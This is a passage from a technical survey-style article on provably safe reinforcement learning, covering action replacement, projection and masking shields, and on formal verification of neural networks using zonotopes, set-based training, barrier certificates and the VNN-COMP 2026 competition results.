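| Masking | 0.36 | 0.12 | spread evenly over the safe range |

Random replacement makes the agent explore more, even late in training when it should mostly use what it has learned. Projection makes it try the edge of the safe range far too often. Masking preserves the agent's pattern of exploration, but the survey's version requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range. When the cart is next to the wall at 0.5, only actions from −1 to −0.2 are safe, so no safe interval is centred on zero.

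The designer must also decide which action the agent should learn from. If the agent proposed 0.9 and the cart carried out 0.4, the program can credit the reward to either the proposed or the executed action. It can also credit 0.9 but subtract a penalty for the intervention, or learn from both the penalised proposal and the executed action. The right choice depends partly on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms assume that their data come from the agent's current behaviour, and an action substituted by the safety check violates this assumption. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions the agent did not choose.

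### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms (counting the discrete and continuous versions of PPO separately) and repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

No agent with a safety function violated the limits, as expected from the proof. The unprotected agents violated them during training, even after their performance had levelled off. Replacement earned the highest reward on average and needed fewer interventions than projection. Penalizing interventions helped further, and with the penalty both replacement and projection outperformed the average unprotected agent on the quadrotor.

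On the quadrotor, learning from the executed action helped agents that used projection but hurt those that used replacement. On the pendulum, an agent trained this way with discrete PPO and projection still needed correction in 28% of steps after training, while one trained with the penalty needed none.

The survey recommended replacement for its simplicity and advised against projection unless the user already has a suitable controller. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, and actions at the edge of the safe range often left few safe actions for the next step. I would be cautious about this ranking because the safe set in both tasks surrounds the state the agent is supposed to reach, so staying safe and earning reward are almost the same thing, whereas in traffic they often conflict.

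### Learning through a projection

Two papers from 2025 examined why projection makes learning harder and how to fix it. In the cart example, proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 both become 0.4 and earn the same reward. If the best action is 0.2, an agent that proposes 0.9 gets no indication from the reward that it should propose a lower value. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing and ask whether the projection should belong to the environment or to the policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions.

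If the projection belongs to the environment, the agent's policy updates don't account for it. Many algorithms train a critic, a second network that estimates the long-term reward of an action, and adjust the policy in the direction that raises this estimate. A perfect critic would give the same estimate for every proposed action above 0.4, because the projection changes them all to 0.4, and so give no direction. If the projection belongs to the policy, the program differentiates through it. Its output is constant for these proposals, so the derivative is zero.

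Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable performance is the same in both cases. For some algorithms with random policies, every training update is also identical. For deterministic policies the two versions differ, and in their experiments the environment version usually did better at first. In practice a critic is never perfectly flat, whereas the zero derivative always blocks learning in the direction of the projection.

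The remedy is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. A proposal of 0.9 is then penalized 25 times as heavily as one of 0.5, so the agent again has an incentive to move its proposals toward the safe range. When the projection is part of the policy, a simple penalty can only push proposals to the edge of that range. The paper therefore adds a second critic that estimates future penalties and can move proposals further inside.

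With these remedies, at least one policy version matched or beat the penalised environment version on each of four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. These results use the best of four penalty weights for each method, so a guessed weight may give worse results. The penalty can also hurt performance. It slightly reduced the performance of agents with random policies in a navigation task where the shortest path ran close to obstacles.

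Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn in a differentiable simulator. The program calculates how the reward depends on an action by applying the chain rule to the simulated physics, rather than estimating it from many trials. This often reduces the number of trials needed, but a safeguard with a zero derivative blocks the calculation completely when there is only one action variable, as with the pendulum. Two of ten pendulum runs with projection got stuck, compared with one of ten without a safeguard.

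Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues introduced an alternative, the ray mask, in 2024. It moves each action towards the centre of the safe set and works for any convex set, so it avoids the survey's restriction to boxes. In the cart example it also turns 0.9 into 0.36, and its derivative is 0.4, which weakens the learning signal but does not remove it. Walter and colleagues added a curved version that changes safe actions less, turning 0.3 into about 0.26 instead of 0.12, and 0.9 into just under 0.4.

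On the quadrotor, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better, the gradient-based agent scored −157 without a safeguard, −333 with plain projection and −251 with the plain ray mask. Adding a penalty on the distance between proposed and executed actions raised projection's return to the level without a safeguard, and the curved ray mask with this penalty did best. PPO improved from −1,710 without a safeguard to about −400 with either safeguard, probably because the safeguard kept it near the target.

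By contrast, the ray mask hurt learning in a household energy task, where the agent controls a battery and a heat pump. PPO scored −2,739 without a safeguard and −339,006 with the ray mask. A safeguard can therefore greatly help learning or ruin it, although the safety guarantee holds either way. On the pendulum, projection made training 4.5 to 5 times slower, and the ray mask made it 7.5 to 10 times slower.

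### Highways, ships and robots

*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski's (2024) dissertation under Althoff, includes a study of highway driving she published with Wang and Althoff in 2020. The agent chooses manoeuvres such as changing or keeping lanes, and a safety layer masks every manoeuvre that could lead to a collision under set-based predictions of the surrounding traffic. If no manoeuvre remains, a fail-safe controller takes over. The team used 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German highways and kept 20% of the scenarios for testing. In each scenario, they removed one car and gave the agent that car's starting state and final position. They tried a simple network and one with memory.

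| Agent | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, no safety layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Simple, no safety layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| With memory, safety layer | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Simple, safety layer | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The figures exclude collisions that other cars caused, for example by driving into the agent from behind, because recorded cars cannot react to it.

When the researchers removed the layer after training, the two agents trained with it collided in 23% and 27% of scenarios. They had never experienced the dangerous situations from which the unprotected agents had learned. Agents trained without the layer caused no collisions once it was added, and they reached the goal in about 87% of scenarios, as often as the better of the two agents trained with it.

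For training in simulation, adding the layer only at the end looks like the better choice here. Training with the layer needed a third as many steps, but each step took about 49 times as long, so training took about 16 times as long overall. An agent that trains on a real road needs the layer from the start.

Ships follow fewer traffic rules than cars, and they move more slowly, which leaves more time for computation. Krasowski and Althoff built CommonOcean, a maritime counterpart to CommonRoad, and translated the international collision regulations into temporal logic. One rule requires a motor vessel to give way to another that crosses from its right. They checked the formulas on about 500 encounters from recorded ship traffic and found that most vessels complied, which suggests that the formulas match how sailors behave.

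Krasowski and Althoff then used these rules to restrict a learning agent in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024). A search finds manoeuvres that comply with the rules, and the program masks all other actions. According to Krasowski, the agent always complied in critical traffic situations, during both training and operation, and avoided collisions with little reduction in how often it reached its goal. If the other ship breaks the rules, an emergency controller takes over to minimise the risk of a collision, though it cannot guarantee that it will prevent one.

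Thumm and Althoff (2022) used action replacement for robot arms that work near people. Their safety check computes where the person and the arm could move, and stops the arm before the person can come within its reach. In simulation tests, the check also improved learning because it prevented collisions that would have ended training episodes early.

Tests on hardware are rarer. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2023) ran a projection method in real time on a small racing car. Their method uses polynomial zonotopes to track how each reachable state depends on the chosen action, so the computer can turn the requirement to avoid an obstacle directly into a limit on the action.

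### What the guarantee depends on

Krasowski and colleagues stress that safety must be specified in a form that φ can verify. Most of the work they surveyed covers only simple requirements, such as staying near a target or reaching a goal without touching an obstacle. The maritime rules cover more complex requirements, but they took several years of work for one application.

φ also needs a conformant model. If bumps can reach 0.15 m instead of 0.1 m, an action of 0.4 from the centre can take the domed-track cart to 0.55 m, past the wall. Projection is especially exposed to such errors because it often uses up the whole safety margin, whereas the fail-safe action of 0 would still have left 0.35 m.

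The agent's observations must also be correct within known noise bounds. If the sensors place the cart at the centre when it is at 0.2 m, φ accepts an action of 0.4, which takes the cart to 0.64 m even without a bump. For an autonomous car, someone must therefore also verify the perception system, which is much harder than checking an action.

Computing time limits what φ can check, because φ must return a result before the machine acts. Krasowski notes that her methods assume computation takes no time, and she suggests replacing them with anytime verification like Gruber and Althoff's.

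An overcautious φ can also make the agent useless, like the survey's example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever. Krasowski found a milder version in her study of urban driving. Checks on lane changes and lane following helped the agent reach its goal more often, but adding a check for intersections made it reach the goal much less often. That check ignored right-of-way rules, as on the Munich commuter route, so the car waited until the intersection was certain to be clear.

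## Proving properties of the neural network itself

A safety function checks the actions a network proposes by calculating where they lead, so nobody has to know how the network chose them. This doesn't work for a network that classifies traffic signs, because no simple rule gives the correct label for an image. For such cases, Althoff's group tries to prove properties of the network itself.

The task is to prove that no input in a given set produces an output in a given unsafe set. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all images in which each pixel differs from a given photo by at most ε, and the unsafe outputs are those that give a wrong label the highest score. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel an image. Attack algorithms search for such changes, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. Even for the simplest common type of network,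 finding a proof is NP-complete, and all known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case.

### A zonotope passes through a layer

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b and then applies a nonlinear activation function to each resulting number. The computer can calculate the first two steps exactly for a zonotope. The activation function bends the set, so the computer has to enclose the result.

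The most common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a neuron's input x lies between −1 and 3. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, approximate the function by a line whose slope comes from the two endpoints, here (3 − 0)/(3 − (−1)) = 0.75. The gap between max(0, x) and 0.75x is 0 at x = 0 and 0.75 at both ends, and it is never outside this range. The output therefore always lies within

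0.75x + 0.375 ± 0.375.

The algorithm scales that coordinate of the zonotope by 0.75, shifts it by 0.375 and adds a new generator of length 0.375 for the error.

These errors build up from layer to layer. Let the input be x = 1 + 2β₁, with β₁ between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, the zonotope is 1.125 + 1.5β₁ + 0.375β₂, which ranges from −0.75 to 3, although the true output is never negative. Suppose the next layer subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU. The true input to this second ReLU lies between −1 and 2, but the zonotope ranges from −1.75 to 2. This wider range increases the length of the second error generator from 0.33 to 0.47, and the final zonotope ranges from −0.93 to 2, while the true output lies between 0 and 2. In a deep network with thousands of neurons, the enclosure can become too large to prove anything.

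### Splitting and refining

One remedy is to treat inputs below and above zero separately, so that the first ReLU is a straight line on each piece and adds no error. But every neuron whose input can have either sign may double the number of pieces, so 300 such neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ pieces.

In 2023, Ladner and Althoff instead refined the enclosure. Their method estimates how strongly each neuron affects the output and uses more accurate approximations where they matter most.

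*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) reduces splitting by working backwards from the unsafe outputs, using the fact that the same factors describe the input and the output. In the example with one ReLU, suppose outputs of −0.5 or less are unsafe. The enclosure reaches −0.75, so the first check fails. For an unsafe output, 1.125 + 1.5β₁ + 0.375β₂ would have to be at most −0.5. Even with β₂ at −1, this requires β₁ ≤ −0.83, which means x ≤ −0.67. All larger inputs are therefore safe, so the algorithm only has to recheck the interval from −1 to −0.67. The ReLU is exactly zero there, so the proof succeeds without splitting.

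The same factors also help find real violations. The algorithm picks the factors that push the enclosure furthest into the unsafe set, computes the matching input and runs the network on it. On a set of sentence classifiers, this method found 647 violations within 50 iterations, while a standard gradient attack found 257.

The refinement cut the average number of subproblems by 60% on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and by 65% on the sentence classifiers. Each iteration took longer, but the longest verification time fell by 54% and 38%, respectively. Koller and colleagues also compared CORA with the five leading tools of a 2024 competition on eight benchmarks. CORA, running on a laptop, matched the best result on four. It solved 89% of the sentence classifier cases, while the best tool solved all of them.

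### Networks that control a machine

When a network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, which becomes the network's next input. The computer therefore has to pass the set of states through the network to get a set of control inputs, use both sets to compute the next reachable set, and repeat.

The verification must not treat the set of states and the set of network outputs as independent. Suppose a cart's position changes by x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, the network outputs u = −0.5x, and the cart starts between −1 and 1 m. Each step halves the distance to the centre, so after ten steps the cart is within a millimetre of it. If the calculation ignores that u depends on x, it has to include the case where a cart at 1 m moves another 0.5 m to the right. The computed range then grows by half at every step and extends from −58 to 58 m after ten.

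A zonotope preserves this link between the state and the control input as long as the link is linear, because the two share factors. It can only treat the curved part of a real network's response as an independent error. Kochdumper, Schilling, Althoff and Bak therefore used polynomial zonotopes in 2023, both for single networks and for networks in a control loop. For inputs between −1 and 1, a line approximates the ReLU with errors from 0 to 0.5. The parabola 0.5x + 0.5x² reduces the largest error to 0.125, and its squared term still depends on the state. However, Koller and colleagues write that such representations require too much computation to scale to large networks.

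Graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph, raise a similar difficulty. If only the node features are uncertain, the linear part of a layer can still be computed exactly. If some edges are also uncertain, the layer multiplies one uncertain quantity by another, which is again a reason to use polynomial zonotopes.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

The methods so far take the network as given. In set-based training, Koller and colleagues pass a whole set of inputs through the network at every training step and minimise

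(1 − τ) · L(t, c) + (τ/ε) · ‖Y‖.

L(t, c) is the usual loss, which compares the correct label t with the centre c of the output set Y. The second term measures the size of Y by the lengths of its generators, and τ sets the balance between the two terms. Training then pulls each possible output towards the centre, so small changes to the input have less effect and later enclosures are tighter.

The team compared this with three existing methods on a six-layer image network. TRADES trains on the results of attacks, IBP propagates boxes, and SABR propagates smaller boxes. The table gives percentages of test images. An image counts as proved only if a single zonotope pass, without splitting, shows that no allowed change leads to a wrong label.

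| Images and allowed change | Method | Correct when unchanged | Correct under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.1 | TRADES | 99.4 | 98.4 | 0.0 |
| | IBP | 97.8 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| | SABR | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| | Set-based | 98.8 | 97.5 | 95.9 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10), 2/255 | TRADES | 83.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| | IBP | 46.5 | 42.1 | 36.8 |
| | SABR | 54.2 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
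| | Set-based | 63.9 | 55.2 | 37.8 |

The zeros for TRADES arise because its networks' output sets are too large for this quick proof, although these networks resist attacks best. Set-based training makes proofs possible and loses less accuracy than the two box methods, but it still loses 19 percentage points on the photos. For another 17% of the photos, the attack found no error and the proof also failed, so it is unknown whether the network is robust there. On TinyImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the method proved robustness for only 0.02% of the images.

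The size penalty accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate test on the digits, the proved share was still 89% for networks trained with τ = 0, compared with 94% at τ = 0.1. This is probably because the approximation errors also shift the centre of the output set, so the ordinary loss already discourages them.

Verifying 10,000 digits took about half an hour, whereas slower methods that split the problem can take up to 34 hours. Training takes more computation than usual. The work per step grows with the number of generators, which can equal the number of inputs and neurons combined, though a graphics processor does much of this work in parallel.

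### Barrier certificates and monotone networks

Two 2026 papers from TUM take the idea of building verification into the network further. In the first, the network itself is the proof of safety because it serves as a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the state that is positive on all unsafe states, zero or negative on all starting states, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. No trajectory can then cross from the starting states to the unsafe ones. For example, if a cart at position x drifts towards the centre with velocity −x, starts within 0.5 m of the centre and has walls 2 m from it, then B(x) = x² − 1 is a barrier certificate. At x = ±1, where B is zero, it changes at the rate 2x · (−x) = −2. The certificate covers all future time, so there is no need to compute the reachable set step by step.

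Finding such a function is harder for complicated systems. Earlier tools train a network on sample states, check it with a separate program and retrain it if the check fails. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) instead compute the loss from sets that enclose all the relevant states. A loss of zero proves that all three conditions hold everywhere.

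The method succeeded on all 13 test systems, which have two to nine state variables, from each of ten random starting points. On a system with eight variables, the strongest rival, FOSSIL, succeeded in 80% of runs and took 48 seconds on average, while the new method took one second. On another system, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19. Success also depends on choosing a suitable network, as the simplest network never reached a loss of zero on that same system. A failed run leaves open whether the system is safe. The method also assumes exactly known dynamics without disturbances, so it does not yet protect against modelling errors as a disturbance set does.

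The second paper avoids passing sets through the network at all. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference Φ₊ − Φ₋ of two parts that can never decrease when an input increases. They ensure this by using only the absolute values of the weights, together with increasing activation functions. If each input lies between a lower and an upper limit, the output lies between

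Φ₊(lower) − Φ₋(upper) and Φ₊(upper) − Φ₋(lower).

Two ordinary evaluations of the network therefore give the bounds. How tight they are depends on how the network divides the function between its two parts. For a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, one division gives the range −2 to 2 and another gives −1 to 1. Every division gives a range at least 2 wide, because the function rises by 1 and falls by 1. Training penalises the width, which favours divisions that give tighter bounds.

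On eight-layer networks trained on a simple test function, the bounds were 5% wider than those of α-CROWN, a leading method, but took about one 20,000th of the time to compute. They were also tighter than a zonotope's. With two layers, the zonotope was much better, since the monotone bounds were almost six times as wide as the true range. Fingerhut and colleagues also applied a network repeatedly to predict the water levels in a system of tanks. The bounds stayed close to the sampled states, whereas the zonotopes for an ordinary eight-layer network grew without limit. But the tank system is monotone, which suits the method. Fingerhut and colleagues also point out that the bounds apply to the network and not to the system it models, so using them for a real machine would again require conformance.

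### How large a network can be

The best comparison of current tools is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. A tool solves a case by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. CORA came sixth of 13 with 1,056 points. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344, and Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

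| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 897 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 184 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 | not entered |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 | 0 |
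| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | not entered |

CORA scored on 13 of the 24 main benchmarks and averaged 81 out of 100 points on those, so its rank mostly reflects the other 11, on which it solved nothing or did not compete. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network, but some of its cases change only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny but much harder to verify, because their attention layers multiply uncertain quantities by each other.

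The results on traffic signs are discouraging for self-driving cars. The benchmark uses networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters whose weights are mostly restricted to −1 and 1. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

### What a robustness proof leaves open

A verification program can produce a wrong proof. Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounded numbers, so an output very close to a limit can fall on the other side in practice. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for checking counterexamples, but they acknowledge that borderline cases remain. The tools also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and CORA received one. A longer-term aim of the competition is to require proofs that a separate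 program can check.

The output requirement may also miss what matters. Most image benchmarks require the network to give the correct label for every small change to a test image, which is possible because a person has already labelled that image. For a new, unlabelled image taken on the road, a proof can show that small changes do not alter the network's label, but that label may be wrong for all of them. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the requirements instead cover the network's turn advice over whole ranges of flight states, which is closer to what a pilot needs to know.

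Choosing the input set is harder still. A limit on the change to each pixel is easy to write down, but it does not describe a dirty lens or a sign half hidden by a branch. Some benchmarks put a second network in front of the classifier to generate realistic distortions. CORA solved all 72 cases in one such benchmark, but those proofs cover only the distortions the second network can produce. The indoor benchmark in the table starts from real camera movement, and CORA proved 90 of its 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.
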